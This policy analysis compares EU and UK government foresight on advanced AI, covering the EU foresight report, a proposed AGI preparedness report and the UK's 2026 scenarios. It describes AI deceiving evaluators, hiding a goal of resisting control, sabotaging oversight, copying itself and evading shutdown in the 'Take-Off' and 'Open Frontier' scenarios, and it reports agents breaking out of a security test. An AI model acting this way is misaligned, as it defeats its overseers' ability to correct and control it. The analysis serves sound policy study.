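The 2025 report is a communication, a document that sets out the European Commission's views or plans for other EU institutions. The Commission sent it to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, the day it came out. The report states the Commission's official position and has no disclaimer like those of Policy Horizons Canada, so a passage about people losing control of AI would have been an official warning.

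This report describes only one future, although foresight normally involves several. The European Commission envisions a "resilient EU 2040" that is peaceful, democratic and prosperous, and where people "confidently use safe technologies that make their lives better". The report sets out eight areas for action to achieve this. Staff drew on existing EU strategies, a public call for evidence, and consultations with think tanks, member states and ESPAS. The Commission calls the report "transitional" and promises a full range of foresight methods from 2026. The report recommends "stress-testing" EU policies but does not test any itself, and its scenario would have been a weak test because it assumes everything has gone well.

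The policy half of the report is also hard to use because most of its recommendations begin with "the EU should" and do not specify who will act or by when. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, responded formally in *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), which appeared in the EU's Official Journal almost ten months later.

### One mention of superintelligence

The European Commission calls AI a "force multiplier" because it can give many people abilities that only governments or experts used to have, including carrying out cyberattacks and making advanced bioweapons. The Commission's source is an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei also writes in the essay that AI smarter than Nobel prizewinners in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, but the Commission leaves out this prediction.

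The Commission then calls for "urgent reflection on various scenarios, including the extremes". The extremes could be scenarios about AGI, but they could equally be scenarios of market dominance, since the preceding sentence is about the power of a few large companies. The report contains neither kind of scenario.

The measures for frontier AI are fairly general. The Commission wants companies to be able to develop it safely in Europe, and wants governments to prepare for its effects on jobs and security. It also says the EU should assess and reduce the risks of "misuse, malfunction or misalignment" in the most advanced models. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, so this is the closest the report comes to discussing loss of control. But the Commission does not explain what such a model might do or how to respond if no one could stop it. The report uses the word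 "uncontrolled" about technology only once, in a sentence about disinformation.

The Commission's report lists superintelligence among "new controversial technologies", together with human augmentation, ocean exploration and reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The Commission says the EU should show "ethical and science-based leadership" on all of them and support global arrangements for managing their risks. The report describes no AI more capable than the frontier models of 2025 and does not discuss AI agents. Its mention of superintelligence is therefore not enough to rank it above Canada's and Australia's national strategies by the highest capability considered.

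The Commission devotes a box to sunlight reflection, in which it explains the technology's purpose, names a country that is investing in it and points out that no international framework governs it. It could have written a similar box about superintelligence, which several companies say they are trying to build. The boxes come from horizon scanning led by ESPAS, and only one of the four deals with AI. In that box, the Commission suggests that language models could use data from people's nervous systems to influence how they vote. The idea is imaginative, but it concerns manipulation by people who control the AI.

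The report probably leaves out AGI because it covers so many subjects. It has 16 pages for war, climate change, ageing, migration, democracy and technology, and only about one of them is on AI. But the Commission had received Glenn's paper on AGI for its research programme two years earlier, and a few sentences would have been enough to say that AI might come to match people at most cognitive work and that this would affect nearly all the other subjects. For example, the report projects that the EU will have 17 million fewer people of working age in 2040 than in 2023, but with AGI the bigger problem might be too few jobs.

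### Dependence on foreign technology

The Commission is much more specific about dependence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure, which exposes Europe to espionage, service interruptions and economic pressure. The Commission wants Europe to have its own advanced AI models, secure data centres and "AI gigafactories" (very large computing centres). It also wants officials to check how EU and national policies affect Europe's independence. It admits that independence may cost more and make the economy less efficient in the short term.

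Data centres would solve only part of this problem, because an American company could still withdraw a model that a European benefits agency was running on computers in Europe. According to Negele and colleagues, the best European models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones in late 2025, and Europe had only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. Five gigafactories would add about 500,000 advanced chips, while OpenAI expected to own more than a million by the end of 2025.

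A delay of 6 to 12 months matters little to an agency that uses AI to sort letters, but last year's model may not be enough for a hospital defending its network against attackers who use this year's. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported for late 2026, agents that are 6 to 12 months behind can handle tasks only a third to a tenth as long. That would be a large disadvantage in cyber defence, although the 6-to-12-month gap was measured with knowledge and reasoning tests and might be different for long tasks.

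### More detailed work, and the missing 2026 report

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, examined the technology more closely in its *Generative AI Outlook Report* of June 2025, which covers AI that produces text, images, code or sound. Specialists from several disciplines reviewed generative AI's abilities, technical trends such as agents, and effects on the economy and society. They also discussed its use in fields such as health care and education, and the EU laws that apply to it, mainly the AI Act and data laws. An expert review like this can show officials which laws cover existing products. It is less suited to testing whether those laws would still work if AI became far more capable, which would require scenarios.

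Researchers have since written scenarios for the EU. *The futures of artificial intelligence* (Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) presents three for European research and innovation and stresses how uncertain AI's development is. It recommends acting despite the uncertainty, using AI more widely to become competitive, and finding a distinctly European approach. Kerstin Cuhls, one of the team, also co-wrote the article on five scenarios for 2040 that include AGI and ASI. People who do foresight work for the Commission are therefore thinking about AGI, even if its main foresight report has not covered it.

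The 2026 Strategic Foresight Report was supposed to be the first to explore alternative futures "in a coherent way across different policies". This would have been the most important change from 2025, because officials could have tested AI policy against the same futures as other policies, such as pensions. The Commission asked the public for evidence between 11 December 2025 and 22 January 2026. According to Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, a Norwegian page that tracks the initiative, the report was to cover the EU's long-term role in the world and the geopolitics affecting it.

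By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a finished report. The description of the plan does not mention AI, though it would be difficult to write about geopolitics in 2026 without it. The report, if it appears, is best judged by whether AI's capabilities differ between its scenarios. If its four scenarios vary in trade and war but all assume AI as it was in 2026, the report would repeat the main weakness of the Australian briefing.

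### Was policy ahead of foresight?

In May 2025, four months before the foresight report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference that when the current budget was negotiated, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning ...". She now expected this to happen "already next year" (quoted in Negele et al.).

The remark is too vague to score as a forecast, because von der Leyen did not define human reasoning or say how close AI would have to come to it. But it has held up well, unlike the 2023 workshop's prediction that AI was unlikely to prove new theorems by 2035. The speech was also about the need for a budget that allows for surprises, which is a reasonable lesson to draw from a prediction that was wrong by decades.

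In April 2025, the Commission published the AI Continent Action Plan, its main strategy for building up European AI. The plan raises the possibility that the next generation of frontier models will be a leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities". Officials had put AGI into a formal strategy five months before the foresight report left it out. The plan's response was mostly to invest in computing power. The European Commission's later strategy on adoption, the *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), opens with AI's "unprecedented pace" but presents this as an opportunity for industry and the public sector.

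The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, went furthest in addressing loss of control. It has special rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which are models so capable that they could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The preamble lists problems of control and models that copy themselves among the possible risks.

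In July 2025, independent experts completed a Code of Practice that developers can use to show they comply. It names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, along with cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are among the companies that have signed it. The foresight report praises it as a model for safety standards, but does not mention that loss of control is one of the Code's main subjects.

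| Date | Text | Most advanced AI in it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Act | Powerful general-purpose models, including some that people might not control | Legal duties for developers |
| April 2025 | AI Continent Action Plan | AGI, as a possible next step | Investment in computing |
| May 2025 | Von der Leyen's speech | AI close to human reasoning in 2026 | A more flexible view of budgets |
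| July 2025 | Code of Practice | Models that could escape human control | Risk assessment by developers |
| September 2025 | Strategic Foresight Report | Superintelligence, in a list | Global governance, without details |

The EU's foresight was therefore behind its policy on AGI and loss of control. In Canada, foresight was ahead of policy, since the security workshop considered superintelligence and the national strategy did not. The EU's law was ahead partly because its drafters had to decide what companies would be liable for, and so had to consider specific ways a model could cause harm.

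But the law only sets out what developers must do before they release a model and when something goes wrong. Foresight could have filled the gap by examining how a government would keep hospitals running after a rogue model disabled their computers, or pay for pensions if AI did most of the work and income tax collapsed. The foresight report at least recognises that AI will affect jobs, schools and security together. With a few scenarios, the Commission could have found out which of its plans would fail.

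The Commission also struggled to keep its rules up to date with agents. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, considered agents mainly covered by the rules for general-purpose AI. The AI Office was still assessing the new risks, and the foresight report had not helped it do so.

### The proposal for an AGI Preparedness Report

Negele, Juijn and nine colleagues reviewed about 300 sources between July and November 2025. Most of the team worked for RAND Europe, a research institute, or for CFG, the think tank that produced the five-scenario study mentioned earlier. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at "most economically useful cognitive work", and consider it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They conclude that Europe is not ready because it does not follow frontier AI closely enough, has little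 influence over its development, and has spread its plans across too many departments and countries.

Their evidence on the first point is that the AI Office began with a budget of €46 million, less than half the initial funding of Britain's AI Security Institute, although the Office serves a much larger population and has to enforce a law. It has no authority over defence or national security, which remain with the member states. Germany, the EU's largest country, had no AI safety institute.

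They therefore want the Commission's President to order an AGI Preparedness Report. An independent lead author with high political standing and technical credibility would head a small team, finish the report within about six months, and present the results to the heads of government at the European Council. The model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's economic competitiveness. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, had a team of 11 Commission staff and could speak directly to national leaders.

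The report would have to answer three questions:

- **Prosperity and independence:** How can Europe benefit economically from AGI without depending on foreign suppliers? The team would decide, for example, which uses need European AI and whether Europe could use its control of chipmaking machines as leverage.
- **Institutions and society:** How can governments act fast enough, protect people from attacks and fund public services if workers pay less tax?
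- **International stability:** What kind of global order should Europe support? The options include a worldwide pause above certain levels of risk, a single international AGI project and an American lead.

According to Negele and colleagues, the Strategic Foresight Report looks 10 to 20 years ahead at many subjects and leaves governments free to choose, whereas the AGI report would cover only AGI, address conflicts between goals, and set out who should do what by when. This would make it more like a plan than a scenario exercise, although they also want it to consider both fast and slow progress.

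They give three reasons for writing a report before taking major decisions. First, mistakes would be expensive, since Europe could spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and then find that they were no longer needed for AI. Second, AGI would affect so many policies that separate departments would work against each other. Third, the right policy can depend on technical details. For example, developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more computers, but have increasingly done so by letting them compute for longer before they answer. This makes the amount of computing used in training, on which the AI Act's threshold is based, a poorer guide to what a model can do.

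### Objections to the proposal

The AGI report responds to the complaint that Europe needs action, not another report. It acknowledges that a year after Draghi's report, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of the 383 recommendations, or about 11%, but argues that Draghi still changed how European politicians discuss and measure competitiveness. Many influential reports have had this kind of effect, but it is a weaker defence for a report about AGI. A country can become competitive over 20 years, while the whole argument for the AGI report is that Europe may have much less time.

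A better reply would separate the decisions that need a report from those that do not. Spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres clearly needs one, but the Commission could hire more experts for the AI Office now, without waiting for a report. Negele and colleagues themselves say that this hiring depends mainly on political will, and the new experts would be useful to whoever wrote the report later.

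CFG has already done some of this sorting in *AI Preparedness*, which identifies twenty policy options intended to work across its five scenarios. These range from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own improvement. Like the no-regrets measures from the Canadian workshop, the options do not depend on when AGI arrives. But a think tank cannot make national governments coordinate their armies or budgets. A report presented to those governments' leaders would at least raise the question with people who can.

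Some experts reject the concept of AGI or regard talk of its arrival as advertising for AI companies. The proposal argues that preparing for fast progress is still useful if progress is slow, while preparing for slow progress is dangerous if it is fast. This is true of emergency procedures and technical staff, but not of everything. The proposal's own example of obsolete data centres shows that Europe could waste enormous sums by preparing for the wrong kind of AI. The proposal would be more useful if it said what Europe should do once AI can perform certain tasks, such as running a company's accounts for a year, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

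The plan for the team also contains a conflict. The team would be free of industry pressure, but it would include current employees of frontier AI companies because they know the technology best. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company could give excellent advice on what its models can do but poor advice on whether Europe should buy them. The lead author could reduce this problem by asking such people for evidence and excluding them from policy decisions.

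The proposal's main weakness is that none of its three main questions is whether people could control AGI at all. It describes loss of control as an emergency for which Europe needs faster procedures and as a threat for governments to monitor. The participants in Ottawa who discussed *Rogue ASI* thought that whether people could control such a system should decide whether anyone builds it. If they are right, a report that begins with how Europe can share in AGI's economic benefits could recommend joining a race that Europe should be trying to stop. A good lead author could correct this, since the question about international order allows for a pause, but making control the first question would be safer.

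### What the Commission did in 2026

As far as is known, the Commission has not publicly replied to the proposal. The closest official step was a report by the AI Office in July 2026. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the report as a summary of what more than 100 experts think the EU should do to improve its competitiveness, sovereignty and security in frontier AI. The experts expect frontier AI to drive "one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history". A new Expert Forum on Frontier AI had first met in April.

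This was quick, and the subjects overlap with those in the proposal. However, a summary of 100 opinions is very different from an independent report by one powerful author, who could choose between the opinions and defend the choice to national leaders. The overlap is also weak evidence that the proposal influenced the Commission. Competitiveness and sovereignty were already common themes in EU policy, and two months before the proposal came out, the Apply AI Strategy had announced a "Frontier AI Initiative" for early 2026.

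Events had a more visible effect. In spring 2026, news about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model raised questions about whether the AI Office had the skills to enforce the rules for advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports Virkkunen's answer that 40 people there worked on AI safety. She added that from August 2026 the office could compel companies to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models.

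The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, describes frontier AI as a turning point for both attackers and defenders. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that advanced models could now write working attacks in minutes or hours. Euronews (2026) reported that critics saw the plan as a patchwork of existing tools and new initiatives. The foresight report had mentioned AI's cyber capabilities ten months earlier, but only in a list of examples. The Commission acted after a particular model had demonstrated them.

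The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published in November, goes further than any earlier text in describing loss of control as something that has already happened. Its first paragraph lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" beside Russian attacks and wildfires. The Commission does not name the incident but probably means the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its chapter on the economy, the programme promises a blueprint for AI in five industries, support for European chips and computing, and stronger cyber defences, of which only the last would help against rogue agents.

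The Commission's President could still order the AGI report, but it might arrive only just in time. Negele and colleagues suggest that emergency procedures could begin when AI can reliably complete month-long tasks by itself. If the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling at the current pace, it will grow from about a week in November 2026 to a month in the summer of 2027. A team that started work on the report in December 2026 would finish in June 2027. Agents might take longer to become reliable at month-long tasks, because METR's measure commonly requires only a 50% success rate.

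## How foresight reaches policy: the United Kingdom's scenarios and the research

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios of AI in 2030 for an international summit in 2023. In June 2026 it published five more for the whole of government. Britain is a useful comparison because GO-Science stated its purpose, which was for officials to test their policies against the scenarios. The newer set also includes an AI system that outperforms experts at nearly everything and hides its goals from the people who run it. Neither Policy Horizons Canada nor Australia's PM&C included such a system in its scenarios.

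### The scenarios of 2023

A week before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the Government Office for Science published *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023). The paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, although many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely. The experts' estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to never. The paper also presented five scenarios so that officials could prepare proposals without first resolving these disagreements.

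The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the full versions of the scenarios and the method. The team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five: AI's capability, who has access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each of the five had two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. A vote relies less on the authors' taste than the selection for the Ottawa workshop did, but it can still exclude a plausible scenario because voters find it dull.

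Of the five scenarios, *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* has the most capable AI. A large company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for weeks with little oversight. Evaluators cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it has detected that they are testing it, and some researchers fear that it could rewrite its own code and become a superintelligence. In the other four, powerful open-source agents cause accidents and attacks, automation provokes a public backlash, criminals exploit a flood of cheap AI tools, or AI disappoints its investors.

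GO-Science left new British policies out of all five scenarios so that officials could try out their own. It also included no mostly favourable scenario, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action.

*AI Disappoints*, the scenario with the least capable AI, became outdated fastest. In it, AI still struggles with complex reasoning in 2030 and usually needs close supervision, but by mid-2026 GO-Science itself found that AI systems were operating with high autonomy.

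### The five futures of 2026

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) worked on the second set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), with the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The new set keeps the earlier uncertainties but separates job losses from adoption, because a country could use AI everywhere and still employ as many people as before. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six scales. A 5 for security means that AI is safe and obedient, and even a 1 for capability means much better AI than in mid-2026.

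| Future (closest one from 2023) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

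In *Slow Burn*, AI writes nearly all code but is poor at open-ended work, and most organisations give it little freedom. *Open Frontier* has equally capable AI, but models that anyone can download are almost as good as the best private ones. This benefits small firms, but it also lets criminals automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Occasionally an operator loses control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down.

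*Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* also share a level of capability, with AI able to do most of what a remote worker does. In *Augmented Growth*, laws, habits and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In *Transformation Economy*, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, and much of the profit leaves Britain. This pair is probably the most useful part of the set for an economic department, because the differences come from ownership and adoption, which governments can influence more easily than the pace of research.

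*Take-Off* begins in 2029, after AI has automated AI research. During training, the leading system acquired a goal of resisting human control without its makers noticing. It sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Officials who are racing China dismiss the concerns and give the AI control of critical systems. GO-Science adds that by 2040 this could, in the most extreme case, threaten humanity's existence.

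GO-Science defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks. Three of its five futures include AGI by that definition, though it advises officials not to fixate on the term. The AI in *Take-Off* falls slightly short of superintelligence as most of the other exercises define it, because it far outperforms experts only in certain domains.

*Open Frontier*, one of GO-Science's two least capable futures, includes rogue AI systems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left this possibility out of the Ottawa workshop, where they used only controllable versions of AI below the level of AGI. It was a sensible future to include, since OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face a month after GO-Science published it.

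### How far ahead the new set looks

The middle futures may expect AI to advance too slowly. GO-Science reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling roughly every three months, but its annex gives a doubling time of about seven months. In the middle futures, which describe 2029 and 2030, AI can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. Starting from 12 hours, AI would reach that level in spring 2028 at the slower rate and in early 2027 at the faster one.

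These measurements do not show that *Augmented Growth* will arrive in 2027. GO-Science warns that they cover structured work such as programming, and its middle futures also require AI that rarely makes mistakes and can sustain working relationships. But a department that waits until 2030 to prepare for AI that can complete month-long tasks could be nearly three years late.

*Augmented Growth* has a different fault, which is that it seems to assume British intervention although GO-Science says the scenarios include none. GO-Science added it to balance risks with opportunities, which is reasonable, since officials also need to know whether a policy would waste a good opportunity. But in this future the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI, and the British government could hardly have joined that agreement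 without intervening. A department that tests a policy in this future is therefore relying on a diplomatic success that the government still has to achieve.

### Who has used them

GO-Science intends the new set to be a "shared baseline" for planning across government. Besides stress tests, it recommends backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. It also recommends that officials consider how an unexpected shock would affect their plans, such as the discovery that safety checks everyone relied on do not work. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes these plans in detail but names no department that had carried them out.

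There is less evidence of actual use. Before the 2023 summit, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* listed the paper containing the scenarios among the documents the government was publishing. *Frontier AI*, DSIT's discussion paper for the summit, includes the same paper as an annex. The scenarios therefore informed an official process, the middle level of influence, but neither document shows that they changed a delegate's position. Delegates could not have read the final full report, which is dated January 2024 and came out in April 2025.

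In the 2026 report, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) says that departments have widely used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies. It does not name the policies. GO-Science helps departments run such exercises, so it is well placed to know, but it also has an interest in showing that its work is popular.

The best-documented case is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios for hospitals and social care. It assumed high AI capability and chose *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*. Staff extended each scenario further into the future and examined its effects on patients, workers and fairness. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and used the transcripts to refine the scenarios. The department clearly used the scenarios in its work, but the published account contains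 no example of a policy that it dropped or changed.

Ministers also have other ways of dealing with the same risks. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next National Risk Register, which informs emergency planning, would include loss of control over AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government keeps all its risks under review and that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk. Chronic risks are medium- to long-term challenges, so the category is a poor fit for a rogue system that shuts down services overnight. In March, Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, answered a question about coordinating preparations across government by pointing to research at the AI Security Institute. If officials moved loss of control into the register's emergencies and credited *Open Frontier* or *Take-Off*, that would be good evidence that the scenario had changed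 a decision.

### What helps foresight reach a decision

Academics and the OECD have studied government foresight on many subjects. The explanations below draw on fewer cases, namely the AI exercises in Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU, and one British example about climate. These cases can suggest what matters but are too few to prove it. Published success stories, such as the case study of CSIRO's work on jobs, are not much stronger evidence.

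Timing helped the first British set, which GO-Science had ready for a summit with a fixed date. Quality suffered, since GO-Science warns that its experts reviewed the scenarios quickly and may have missed evidence. Policy Horizons Canada's scenarios were less well timed, coming out just after the official summary of the consultation on Canada's AI strategy. But good timing is not enough, as PM&C's briefing came out months before Australia's policy on AI in government and had no clear effect on it. The 2026 British set is not tied to any particular decision, so each department has to find its own occasion to use it.

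A senior sponsor seems to matter most when they request the work and have to respond to it. The EU's planned institute for AI in science began with a commissioner's request for advice. An Australian minister called CSIRO's study a "blueprint" at its launch, but no known decision followed. Britain's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wrote the foreword to the 2026 scenarios, but an adviser cannot order departments to use them. The EU case may overstate the value of a sponsor, since the Commission was already interested in a strategy on AI in science.

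**The officials who will decide** were involved in nearly all the exercises, including those with no known effect. Thirteen British departments and agencies, including the Treasury, took part in workshops for the 2026 scenarios. Canadian deputy ministers guided Policy Horizons, and security officials attended the Ottawa workshop. Involvement alone therefore cannot explain why some work influences decisions. It may still be necessary, because someone has to work out what a general scenario means for a particular department. The health department's staff, for example, could judge what *Transformation Economy* would mean for nurses much better than GO-Science could.

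**Closeness to budgets and formal duties** is the rarest of the four. The Government Actuary's Department's *Climate scenario analysis* describes climate scenarios that actuaries developed in workshops with the Ministry of Justice, which used the work in its reporting on climate risks. AI scenarios may be used in a similar way in finance. In the parliamentary answer *Financial Services*, Treasury minister Livermore (2026) said that the Bank of England intended to examine the effects of AI adoption under various scenarios. The Bank already acts on such exercises, since a commercial bank that does badly in its regular stress tests may have to hold more capital.

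A British department that does badly in GO-Science's test faces no consequence. The Treasury could easily change this by requiring any department that wants money for a programme lasting beyond 2030 to state how the programme would perform in each of the five futures. Officials would be tempted to write this statement after they had made up their minds, but the Treasury could at least reject a proposal that made sense only in *Slow Burn*.

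### Comfortable futures and other obstacles

Officials tend to prefer futures in which their present plans work. The health department partly resisted this temptation by keeping *Take-Off* and extending it to more extreme conditions. However, it changed the definition of security. GO-Science's definition includes whether people will be able to control AI, while the health department redefined security as whether governance could manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". A hospital manager may find the department's version more practical, but it assumes that people will be able to control AI, which they cannot do in *Take-Off*.

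The department also dropped both futures in which AI progress slows. This is bolder than assuming AI will stay as it is, but it leaves a different risk untested. A health service that trained fewer doctors because it expected excellent AI would be seriously short of them in *Slow Burn*, and planners using only these three scenarios would miss that risk.

The scenarios' names have also become milder. *AI "Wild West"* is now *Open Frontier*, *AI Disrupts the Workforce* is now *Transformation Economy*, and the scenario in which a deceptive AI controls critical systems is called *Take-Off*. The content of *Take-Off* became harsher, with its safety score falling from 4 to 1, although someone who read only the titles would think the opposite.

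Backcasting carries a similar risk because it starts from a future that officials want. It is a good way to plan, but a department that used only backcasting would never have to consider its plan failing. Involving outsiders can help. When GO-Science had researchers show the 2023 scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits and cared more about safety than capability. The study was small and quick, but it suggests that who takes part affects which futures seem natural.

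Five futures without probabilities also make a poor baseline. Suppose the Treasury forecasts income tax from *Slow Burn*, in which few people lose their jobs, while the health department plans its workforce from *Transformation Economy*, in which many do. Both could claim to have used the shared scenarios, but their plans would contradict each other. GO-Science has reasons for leaving out probabilities, and in 2023 it called quantitative forecasting a limited tool for AI. It could avoid most of the problem by requiring departments to test every major plan against at least one future from each of its three levels of capability, including one they consider unlikely.

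### Testing whether foresight changes minds

Defenders of foresight can argue that it influences policy in ways that documents don't record. GO-Science says that scenarios expose blind spots and challenge assumptions. An official who leaves a workshop less certain about AI might negotiate a shorter contract two years later without recording the workshop as a reason. This is plausible, but the same argument could defend a workshop that had no effect, so it needs to be tested.

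GO-Science could run a randomised trial with 40 policy teams that each have to make a decision about AI within a year. Every team would first write down what it expects AI to do by 2030, which option it prefers and what would change its mind. Twenty teams, chosen at random, would then attend a scenario workshop. The other 20 would spend the same time discussing their policy without scenarios, because time to think might improve a plan by itself.

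Three months later, assessors who did not know which teams had seen the scenarios would check whether each of the 40 revised plans could cope with all five futures, and whether it named a warning sign and a response. If 12 of the 20 scenario teams had added a warning sign and only 5 of the others had, that would be fairly good evidence that the scenarios changed how officials think. A result of 12 against 10 could easily be chance. After a year, GO-Science could compare the final decisions with the teams' first answers to see whether the new thinking had lasted.

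The test would have flaws. Officials in different teams talk to each other, which would make the groups more alike. Participants might add warning signs only because they knew the organisers liked them. A flexible plan can also be worse than a firm one if flexibility is expensive, so the assessors would have to consider costs.

The aim of a shared baseline is easier to check. Once a year, GO-Science could ask every department what it assumes about AI's abilities and unemployment in 2030, and publish how much the answers differ. If departments that had worked with the scenarios came to agree with each other sooner than the rest, that would be stronger evidence that the scenarios had helped. Growing agreement across all departments would not be enough, since all officials read the same news.
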